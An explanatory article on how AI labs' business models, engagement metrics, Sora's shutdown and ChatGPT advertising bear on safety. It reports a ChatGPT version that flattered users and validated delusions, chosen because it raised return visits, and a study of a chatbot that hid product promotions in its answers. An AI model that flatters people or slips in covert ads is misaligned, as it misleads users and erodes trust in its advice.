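# Why AI labs build products that compete for attention, and how their structure and leadership affect safety

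## How did AI research labs come to run mass consumer products?

An AI lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models, especially large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to generate new text. Most people encounter these models as chatbots. In the 2010s the leading labs mostly published research and had few customers. By the end of 2026 the largest consumer chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, had more than 1.2 billion users a week, and OpenAI and its competitors were selling subscriptions, advertising and business software to help pay for their models. Part of the debate about AI safety is therefore now about what a company gains when people use its chatbot more, and who in the company has the authority to hold a product back.

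### From laboratory to a billion users

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches human experts at most economically valuable mental work. The research needed more money than donors gave, so in 2019 the non-profit set up a for-profit arm that could take investment. By 2025 Microsoft alone had put in at least $13 billion (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then written that the whole undertaking might take "trillions of dollars".

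OpenAI did not release a consumer product until ChatGPT in November 2022. Its revenue reached $1 billion within a year, $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024, and $2 billion a month by March 2026. OpenAI (2026) gave these figures when it announced $122 billion of new investment, and also explained why a lab would want a mass product. In what the company calls its flywheel, more computing power makes better models, better models make better products, and the products bring in users and revenue that pay for more computing power.

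The usual measure of the audience is weekly active users, the number of different people who use a product at least once in a week. ChatGPT had 500 million in March 2025 and 700 million that August, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). It reached 900 million in late February 2026. On 31 July OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users". This figure is looser because it covers all the company's products, including the programming tool Codex, and OpenAI did not state whether it was counting by the week, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, so the milestone came about seven months late, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Growth then picked up, and OpenAI's *DevDay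 2026 Recap* (2026), from 29 September, gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. In early December the company told reporters that ChatGPT had passed that number and that more than 100 million of its users were paying, which means roughly eleven in twelve pay nothing, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

Altman had described the change in a May 2025 message to his staff, which OpenAI (2025) published. "We started OpenAI as a research lab," he wrote. In two and a half years it had also become "a global product company serving hundreds of millions of users" and, more recently, an infrastructure company, building the computing systems that run its models. It would also operate one of the largest non-profits. Altman thought each of these "could be its own large company". He wrote the message when OpenAI appointed Fidji Simo, then head of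 the grocery delivery firm Instacart, as CEO of Applications, in charge of the product and business teams. The non-profit kept formal control of the whole organization. Days earlier, Kahn reported, OpenAI had given up an attempt to end that control.

### The "super assistant" plan

OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT became public through the US government's lawsuit against Google over its dominance in internet search. The exhibits for the 2025 hearings on remedies included documents from firms that might compete with Google, among them an OpenAI paper entitled "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy" (H1 means the first half of the year). Press accounts have sometimes placed the paper in early 2025, but the exhibit list in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025) dates it 2 December 2024. The department posted it in April 2025, with heavy redactions.

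In the paper, OpenAI said it wanted to build an assistant that "deeply understands you and is your interface to the internet", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT future just revealed*. According to the longer extracts in 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone*, this "super-assistant" would have "T-shaped" skills. It would be broadly competent at tedious daily tasks, such as finding a home, joining a gym or keeping a calendar, and deeply expert in a few hard ones, starting with coding. It would be available on the web, on phones, by email and through other companies' products, such as Apple's Siri.

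The list of competitors has drawn the most comment. OpenAI named the rival chatbots Claude, Gemini and Copilot for the near term. In what it called the broader game, it added search engines, browsers and "even interactions with real people", as The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* reported. OpenAI was counting time with other people as competition, though its paper's examples suggest something more ordinary than the plan to replace friendship that some readers have inferred. A person who asks ChatGPT about a lease or a holiday may otherwise have asked a lawyer or a colleague.

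OpenAI planned no new ways of charging in the first half of 2025. It wanted to build enough usage to test new sources of revenue in the second half, and expected to look for ways to earn from free users in 2026. It also planned two "moats", or defences against competitors, to raise daily use, but the explanation of how they would do so is redacted. The company listed its independence from advertising as an advantage: "We don't rely on ads, giving us flexibility on what to build." ChatGPT was carrying advertisements by early 2026, little more than a year later. The planners seem to have expected pressure to earn more revenue, because they also warned, in a passage quoted by Tom's Guide, that "growth and revenue won't line up forever".

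### How companies measure use and shape answers

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by visits, messages, time spent or days active. Someone who sends a chatbot forty messages over five evenings is more engaged than someone who asks it one question. Retention is the share of users who are still using a product, or still paying for it, after a given time. If a hundred people try a chatbot in January and forty still use it in April, its three-month retention is 40%.

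Counts of active users are cruder. The student and the cook each count once in the weekly total, and only the student is counted on more than one day in the daily totals. In August 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, Newsio also reported more than 3 billion messages a day. That is about thirty messages a week per user, though a small group of very heavy users could account for much of the average. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT's growth with Facebook's, which took eight and a half years, but Facebook's billion in 2012 were monthly users, an easier mark to reach.

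A language model first learns from text and only continues whatever it receives, so given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may produce three more quiz questions. Post-training is the later training a company uses to shape how the model answers people, so that it replies "Lima". Much of post-training relies on a reward signal, a score used to train the model to favour some answers over others. If users press the thumbs-up button more often on replies that open with a compliment, and the company turns those presses into scores, the model will learn to open with compliments.

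In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of its live product to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old version. For example, it might give one user in a hundred a chatbot that ends each answer with a question, then check whether they are more likely to come back the next day. Personalisation means fitting a product's answers and features to one user, often by remembering earlier conversations. A chatbot that has learned that someone is vegetarian, for instance, leaves meat out of a recipe months later.

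OpenAI judged new models by how much people used them, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. The share of users who returned each day and each week became a key measure of success for ChatGPT.

### Three routes to the consumer market

OpenAI and Anthropic are both research labs that went on to build products, but those products developed in different directions. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and its chatbot, Claude, is open to anyone, but few people use it outside work. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini. It also put companies' share of Anthropic's business at 80%, and noted that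 Anthropic had stayed out of image generators, AI browsers and shopping tools. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it reported that more than 11,900 organisations and "prosumers" (individuals who buy at a professional level) had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic therefore has to worry much more about losing a few very large buyers than about how often individuals open the app.

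Google, Meta and Microsoft, by contrast, already had billions of users and profitable businesses, and they brought AI research into them. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own research group in 2023. Meta built a laboratory in-house and put its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and based its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models. Unlike a laboratory, these companies have distribution, meaning they can put an assistant in front of people who never looked for one. The exhibits in the Google case include a commercial agreement with Samsung over Gemini from November 2024, and a Google document about possible terms for a Gemini deal with Apple from April of that year. In its strategy paper, OpenAI complained that "powerful incumbents" would use such channels to favour their own assistants, and argued that people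 should be able to make ChatGPT the default on their phones.

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021 and built its whole business on conversation. Its users talked with invented characters, many of which other users had written. This kind of product is called an AI companion, a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Customers come to a companion mostly to spend time talking, whereas ChatGPT can succeed by finishing a task quickly.

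Revenue is split differently from users. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, so other businesses pay to reach the consumers who use their products. Microsoft sells mainly to organisations. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* lists the company's four sources of income since it began to carry advertising: advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for companies and usage fees from developers. At the start of 2026, about 60% of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses were bringing in most of the revenue by August, months earlier than the company had forecast, according to a CNBC report relayed by IT之家 in *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). Third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter to $10 billion, and business revenue doubled, according to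 the Chinese financial daily 21世纪经济报道 in *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

By rough estimate, OpenAI earned about twice as much as Anthropic from consumers in the first half of 2026, but less than half as much from businesses. OpenAI's growth rates imply revenue of about $12 billion for those six months, of which consumers would have supplied between $6 billion and $7.5 billion. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion. If EMARKETER's 80% business share holds for that period, about $13 billion of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and little more than $3 billion from everyone else.

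Headline figures for 2026 often look larger than these because companies and reporters like to quote an annualised run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months. In September, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources in *Scoop* who put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion a year. Friar, speaking on the record in November, put the annualised figure at about $50 billion, while four times the third quarter's actual revenue is $40 billion. Friar's figure is safer to use than the one in *Scoop*, though it is still a projection.

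People disagree about whether having a billion users shows that a product is valuable. OpenAI treats heavy use as evidence of value, a sign that AI is "becoming part of everyday life". Critics answer that a company that tracks return visits will end up building whatever brings people back. They point to an example from April 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times account, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had won its A/B test on return visits, even though staff had warned that it flattered people, and withdrew it soon afterwards.

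## When does it pay an AI lab to make people use its product more?

Whether an AI lab gains from one more message depends on how it charges, because each chatbot reply costs the lab a noticeable amount to generate on expensive chips. A social network mostly sends people copies of posts that other users made for free, so another minute of scrolling costs it very little. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Newport pointed out that TikTok is so much cheaper to run than a video-generation service that it can stay free and even pay the people who post on it.

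### What one more message earns

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month whether they send ten messages or a thousand. Each extra message costs OpenAI money and brings in no revenue, so within a single month the most profitable subscriber is one who pays and forgets about the product. This isn't true over a longer period, because people who forget about a subscription tend to cancel it when they notice the bill.

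Developers who build on a lab's models usually pay by the amount of text the models read and write. As long as the price is above the lab's cost, the lab makes more money from heavier use and from longer answers, even when shorter ones would be enough. But developers see the bill and can switch to a cheaper model.

Businesses often buy a fixed number of accounts for their staff. As with a personal subscription, each extra message costs the lab money. But a manager decides whether to renew, and managers cut accounts that nobody uses. They may also ask what the messages achieved. Idle conversation with a chatbot costs the lab money and wastes time the employer pays for.

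Free users pay nothing, but a lab that shows ads can earn money from their messages, since each one is another chance to show an ad. Without ads, the lab earns money only from the minority of free users who later subscribe.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the lab one cent. Someone who sends 300 messages a month costs the lab $3 and leaves a margin of $17. If 10% of such subscribers cancel each month, they stay for ten months on average (1 divided by 0.10), and the lab can expect a total margin of $170 from each. Someone who sends 900 messages a month leaves a margin of only $11. But if 4% of these heavier users cancel each month, they stay for 25 months on average, and the lab can expect $275 from each.

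| Messages a month | Monthly margin | Monthly cancellations | Average stay | Lifetime margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $17 | 10% | 10 months | $170 |
| 900 | $11 | 10% | 10 months | $110 |
| 900 | $11 | 6.5% | 15 months | $169 |
| 900 | $11 | 4% | 25 months | $275 |

Tripling the subscriber's use cuts the monthly margin by about a third, so it raises profit only if cancellations also fall by more than about a third, to below 6.5%. At 2,000 messages a month, the subscriber costs as much to serve as they pay, so keeping them longer earns the lab nothing.

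The example assumes that heavier use causes people to stay. Much of the difference in how long real heavy and light users stay probably comes from who they are. A programmer who relies on a chatbot at work sends more messages and is also less likely to leave. If a lab nudges a casual user into sending 600 more messages and that person cancels just as soon, the lab loses $60, as in the second row of the table. The lab can run an A/B test to find out whether the nudge makes people stay, if it follows both groups long enough to see who cancels.

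Free users make it harder for a lab to profit. ChatGPT users sent an average of about thirty messages a week in August 2025, or 130 a month, which would cost $1.30 at one cent each. If free users sent that many, and there were eleven of them for each subscriber, serving them would take about $14 of each subscriber's $17. A lab can reduce this cost by giving free users smaller models and tighter limits.

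Labs still court free users, because their use also pays indirectly. Google has to win back anyone who takes every question to ChatGPT. Conversations and ratings can become training data. *Why Sora failed*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, lists data on viewers' engagement among the advantages that OpenAI's rivals had in video. Habit makes the next product easier to sell, since someone who opens an app every morning will come across its shopping feature without any marketing. Investors also care about audience size, and OpenAI's flywheel depends on it. Nobody can put a reliable number on these benefits, so a company that wants to grow can easily overestimate them.

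### How more use can mean less value

In the example, the lab profits from heavy use because people stay, but people sometimes keep using things they would rather give up. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do, so it takes more use as a sign of more happiness, an assumption economists call revealed preference. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills the bowl of potato chips a guest has emptied, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

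In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and two selves share the decisions. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. It looks ahead, and takes into account that the impulsive self may keep the user there longer than the reflective self would like. The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the person actually wants.

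Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, a property that the researchers call "moreishness".

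The expected value and length of a visit are then:

value = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

length = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants. The second covers the rest of the visit, when the user gains nothing from each further item and loses *W*. If the value would be negative, the user doesn't visit, so the length is zero.

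An example with invented numbers shows why this is a problem for a company. Let *v* be 1.5, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.8. With no moreishness, a visit lasts five items on average and is worth 2.5. Suppose the company changes the product and the average visit grows to 7.5 items. If the new items hold the reflective self's interest for longer (a *q* of about 0.87), the visit is worth 3.75. If they are only more moreish (a *p* of about 0.71), the visit is worth nothing. An A/B test of visit length would give both changes the same score.

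Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only the moreishness of its content, the setting that produces the most use leaves the user with exactly zero value. If the content is any more moreish than that, the user quits. The company would see use rise steadily and then collapse, and could not have predicted the collapse from its data on session length. The researchers also consider a case in which more moreish items are also better. Use and value then rise together at first, but later value falls while use keeps growing. They therefore do not regard every appeal to impulse as harmful.

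These results rest on the strong assumptions that items are independent of one another and do not adapt to the user, and that the reflective self can accurately estimate what it will get from a visit. They also assume that past use does not change what a person wants later, which leaves out an important part of addiction.

The model also describes feeds, which supply the next item automatically, whereas a chatbot's user normally has to think of something to type. That pause gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so moreishness should be lower in a plain question-and-answer tool. Designers can remove the pause, for instance by ending a reply with an offer to do one more thing or by suggesting questions the user can tap. Chatbots also break the assumption that items do not adapt, because each reply responds to what the person has just written. If the model does carry over to chatbots,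 it predicts that session length will be a fair guide to value when people are fixing code and a poor one when they have drifted into conversation at two in the morning. A company that measured only session length could not tell which kind of use it had increased.

### The case that people return to what helps them

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, as when ChatGPT's agent books a doctor's appointment while the user does something else. OpenAI did say that it tracks whether people return each day, week or month, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It also argued that subscriptions align its interests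 with its users', since people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to keep paying.

The worked example supports part of this argument. At a flat price, a lab saves money by solving a problem in two messages instead of ten, as long as the customer stays just as long. A social network funded by advertising doesn't save money this way. Competition also discourages labs from wasting people's time, because users can switch to another chatbot within minutes. Many tasks have a natural end, such as a corrected spreadsheet or a letter to a landlord, and the user can often see whether the result is good. Someone who returns every day with questions about a chronic illness may be getting patient explanations that a doctor may not have time to give. Kleinberg and colleagues would accept much of this. In their model, longer visits are a reasonable sign of happier users when the impulsive self plays no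 part, and they warn against assuming that all online content is addictive.

On the day it published the post, OpenAI also began using reminders during long sessions to ask users whether it was a good time for a break. In the model's terms, a reminder returns the decision to the reflective self. The reminders were gentle, with a button to keep chatting, and OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how they appeared.

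### Are return visits a better measure?

If the model is right, a company learns more about whether people value its product from return visits than from time spent. Impulse can make people stay longer but can't make them start a visit, so a person who comes back has decided on reflection that the visit will be worth more than the alternative. Renewing a subscription is perhaps a stronger sign, since it costs money, although automatic renewal weakens that evidence.

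But a return shows only that the expected value is above zero. In the numerical example, people come back whether their visits are worth 3.75 or 0.1. A company that maximised time spent, and checked only that people were still returning, would drift towards low-value visits, and its figures would look healthy until shortly before people left.

Habit is a more serious difficulty, because people may return without having thought about whether they want to. Opening an app takes a second and very little thought. For people who reach for a chatbot on impulse whenever they feel bored or anxious, return visits have the same flaw as session length.

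Value in the model is relative to *W*, the worth of whatever else the person could be doing, so people also return more when the rest of their life gets worse. Someone who has lost touch with friends may use a chatbot more even if the chatbot hasn't improved. If heavy use was part of the reason they lost touch, the company would be counting the harm it had done as a success.

People can also misjudge whether a product has helped them. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered people and did well on return visits, and a user who feels well advised will come back whether or not the advice was good. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in its August post, when it said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. A lab could ask people weeks later how things turned out, or compare users with similar people who have gone without the product. Kleinberg and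 colleagues cite experiments that made this comparison for social media. People whom researchers induced to stop using it did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

### Sora, a feed with rules

On 30 September 2025, eight weeks after saying it did not want to hold users' attention, OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a feed of short videos. It was released for iPhones in the United States and Canada, at first by invitation only. Users could generate a video by describing a scene, put themselves or their friends in it, and scroll through videos others had made. Altman got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026).

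OpenAI announced rules meant to keep Sora from working the same way. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company wrote that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the app "to maximize creation, not consumption". Users could tell the feed in ordinary language what they wanted to see, the app would periodically ask about their wellbeing, and teenagers had limits by default. OpenAI added that many problems with other apps come from how those apps make money. It planned to make money only by charging for extra videos when demand exceeded the available computing power.

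In *Sora 2*, Altman wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that the app had made their lives better. If most did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those did not work, it would close the service. He also wrote that OpenAI would help people "doom scroll and be angry" if that was what they truly wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he wrote.

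Another reason for doubt, which Gizmodo pointed out at the launch, was that time spent creating is also time spent in the app. Enthusiasts told the analyst Ben Thompson that the real appeal was losing surprisingly large amounts of time making videos, as he reported in Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) also lists familiar signals that the company might use to rank videos, including views, likes, comments and remixes, along with a person's ChatGPT history unless they turned that off.

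Sora reached the top of the US App Store, then lost users and downloads. Downloads fell by 32% between November and December, when most apps do well, according to Appfigures data in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Sacra estimates that downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February. Theize of the audience is less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says users peaked at about one million and fell to about 500,000. Sacra estimates about five million monthly users, though the two figures may cover different periods.

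Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, told Forbes that a ten-second video cost OpenAI about $1.30. According to Windows Central, he assumed 40 minutes of work by a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs these models, at just under $2 an hour. Forbes then estimated a total of $15 million a day by supposing that a quarter of 4.5 million users each made ten videos a day, according to Dataconomy (2025). The cost per video is more believable than the total, because the 4.5 million were downloads and it is unlikely that a quarter of the people who downloaded the app made that many videos. The Journal later reported a cost of about $1 million a day, which would pay for about 770,000 videos at $1.30 each.

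Even at the lower figure, Sora's economics were much worse than those of a text chatbot. Free users could make about five clips a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Someone who used the full allowance would have cost OpenAI about $195 a month, while a $20 subscription would cover the cost of fifteen clips. Most of Sora's revenue came from people on flat ChatGPT plans, so another clip usually brought in no extra revenue.

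OpenAI's rule in favour of creation probably made this worse, because it encouraged people to make new videos rather than watch existing ones, which cost much less to show. If a thousand people watch a clip that cost $1.30 to generate, each view costs about a tenth of a cent.

### Why OpenAI closed it

On 24 March 2026, just under six months after the launch, OpenAI announced in a four-sentence post that it would shut Sora down (Fortune, 2026). The app went offline on 26 April. OpenAI also gave up its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT (Field, 2026, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*) and lost a $1 billion partnership with Disney.

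Most accounts give computing power as the main reason OpenAI shut down Sora. The app was using a great deal of it while all the leading labs were short of processors, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI wanted the chips for its coding and business products and was not prompted by the bills themselves, according to Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, which again draws on the Journal. Each clip therefore cost OpenAI whatever the same chips could have earned elsewhere. An analysis from Fudan University puts the annualised revenue of Anthropic's Claude Code at about $2.5 billion and that of OpenAI's Codex at just over $1 billion. Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," according to eWeek's *From 1M Downloads to Shutdown*.

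In a podcast interview in early April, Altman gave another reason for closing Sora. *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that he wanted to avoid the addictive features that would have made it commercially viable. *What Altman Said on the Mostly Human Podcast*, a partly AI-written post by the video software company Wideframe, quotes him as saying that heavy watching "would have put a series of incentives on us". If the quotation is accurate, Altman was conceding that commercial pressure would have shaped the feed despite OpenAI's rules.

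It is hard to know how much this influenced the decision. In the same interview, Altman said the decision was about how to allocate the company's resources, according to Business Today's *"I felt terrible…," said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026). By then the app had lost half its users, and people inside OpenAI were worried that low-quality videos would damage the brand. Altman's six-month test does not seem to have played any part.

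### Compute as a brake on engagement

In September 2025, a few days before OpenAI's Sora app appeared, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos. Fortune (2025) reported that both companies recommended videos based on what people had already engaged with. Thompson liked Vibes for passive watching and found it calming, though he admitted that almost everyone else preferred Sora. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether TikTok's format could work when nearly everyone involved is a bot.

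Watching costs less to supply, and Meta already had an advertising business that earns money from it. It is unclear how many people use Vibes now, but Meta has kept releasing new products. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* describes a new video model it released in July 2026. *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Meta made Pocket, an app for AI-made games, available across the United States. On 1 December, Meta announced its twelfth new app of the year, for local events, according to *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026).

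OpenAI stopped Sora over compute because each clip was expensive, few people paid extra for one, users were leaving anyway, and OpenAI could make more money using the chips for something else. Hardly any of these conditions apply to a text chatbot with loyal subscribers. Sacra estimates that video needs about 100 times as much computing power as text, which would put the cost of a text reply at little more than a cent. Compute is therefore a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision to shelve an adult mode for ChatGPT.

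High costs also restrain good and bad uses alike. A company would have closed an excellent video tool with the same finances, and cost doesn't prevent harmful conversations that are cheap to run. Costs matter less as chips and models become more efficient, and less still when a company earns money from each reply. A reply costs about a cent, so an advertisement only has to bring in more than that to make a free user's next message profitable.

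## What does advertising change for a chatbot?

OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. A reply costs about a cent, so a $3 click pays for about 300 replies. But advertisers pay to sell something, while the user may have come for impartial advice or to talk about something private.

### From "last resort" to $3 billion

Altman said in 2024 that he found the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). He also called ads a "last resort" as a business model, a remark Storyboard18 repeated when he reversed his position. OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing power, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. It needed the money, as internal documents cited by NYU Stern projected a loss of $14 billion by the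 end of 2026.

By then OpenAI had an executive who knew advertising. Digiday noted that Simo had spent a decade at Meta before she ran Instacart. PPC Land reported in *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* that a "code red" in December 2025 delayed the launch. Simo announced the plan on 16 January 2026. The US test began on 9 February with logged-in adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The more expensive plans had no ads.

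OpenAI had just over 600 advertisers in late March, according to The Star's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). In May it let businesses buy ads themselves through an online tool. It had 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. That article puts the number of countries with ChatGPT ads at 83, but the 26 new countries and the earlier 63 it lists add up to 89, which is also the total given by EconoTimes, a financial news site.

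The annualised run rate of ChatGPT ads passed $100 million in March and reached $1 billion on 31 August. In early December, Sarah Friar said it had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November), according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

Run rates are easy to misread. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) described the March figure as $100 million earned in six weeks, but that was an annual rate, and six weeks at that rate comes to less than $12 million. The December figure reflects the period around Cyber Monday, when shops spend unusually heavily on advertising, and multiplying a peak week by 52 assumes that the whole year will be like it. The jump from $2 billion to $3 billion represents about $19 million of extra revenue if Friar scaled up a single week, or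 about $83 million if she scaled up a month. The $2 billion figure is the safer guide to the size of the advertising business, and it is about 4% of the $50 billion annualised revenue that Friar gave for the whole company in November.

### How the system picks an ad

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarised a post of 21 October 2026 in which OpenAI's engineers described their ad system. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to fit a desk into a small bedroom, then mentions that they rent and can't drill into the walls, then asks what a decent chair costs. Only the whole exchange shows that this person is setting up a home office in a rented room.

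The ads system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. It uses both to search an index for possible ads, such as ones for folding desks. A language model OpenAI trained for this job then interprets the conversation and proposes candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, notes that the model infers what the user wants from several turns.

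Other software checks whether each candidate ad is eligible, relevant and likely to get a response. It removes duplicates and any ads that break OpenAI's policies or would reach someone outside the advertiser's chosen audience. It also keeps each campaign within its budget.

The surviving ads go into an auction, which decides placement and price without the language model. OpenAI calls it a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the textbook version, the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays only as much as it needed to win. Suppose a furniture chain bids $5 a click and has a relevance score of 0.4, while a maker of folding desks bids $3 and scores 0.9. The desk maker wins by 2.7 to 2.0. It pays about $2.22 a click, because $2.22 multiplied by 0.9 matches the chain's 2.0. OpenAI's exact formula may differ.

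A final check can drop an ad that looks inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, and the ad appears below ChatGPT's reply. Separate models and code produce the reply, so it doesn't have to wait for the ad.

Advertisers can give OpenAI "context hints" about which conversations suit their product, but OpenAI matches every ad to a conversation itself. On many websites, advertisers receive some information about a visitor and then bid in real time to show them an ad. OpenAI's advertising staff said in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that the company doesn't use real-time bidding or share conversations with advertisers.

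### OpenAI's published principles

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the January announcement, lists five principles:

- **Mission alignment:** OpenAI pursues advertising to support its mission and make AI more accessible.
- **Answer independence:** Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI keeps them separate and clearly labelled.
- **Conversation privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
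- **Choice and control:** Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads. OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
- **Long-term value:** OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI also excluded users from the test if they said they were under 18 or its software predicted that they were. It did not allow ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

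### Could an advertiser change the answer?

The most obvious danger is that ChatGPT will recommend a worse product because its maker paid. Answer independence rules this out, and the separation between the two systems makes it unlikely by accident. Asad Awan, who works on advertising at OpenAI, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios.

Even if separate software handles the ads, advertising could still shape ChatGPT's answers through A/B tests, which OpenAI uses to help choose between versions. If OpenAI preferred a version because its users clicked on more ads, the answers would change without any ad reaching the model that wrote them. For example, a version that was slightly more likely to suggest replacing a broken dishwasher, and less likely to explain how to repair it, might win such a test. OpenAI's principle forbids this too, and there is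 no public evidence that the company has done it, but only its staff can see which results count when it picks a model.

Outsiders can check for cruder bias by putting the same questions to free and paid accounts many times and counting how often each recommends an advertiser's products. The comparison would miss any bias in a model that both kinds of account use. OpenAI is planning trials with DoubleVerify and IAS, two firms that evaluate where ads appear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Those trials concern whether a conversation suits an advertiser's brand, not whether the answer is impartial.

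Experiments suggest that most people would not notice if a company put ads into its chatbot's answers. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product promotions into its replies. Each of the 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Participants struggled to detect the ads, and they rated the replies with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

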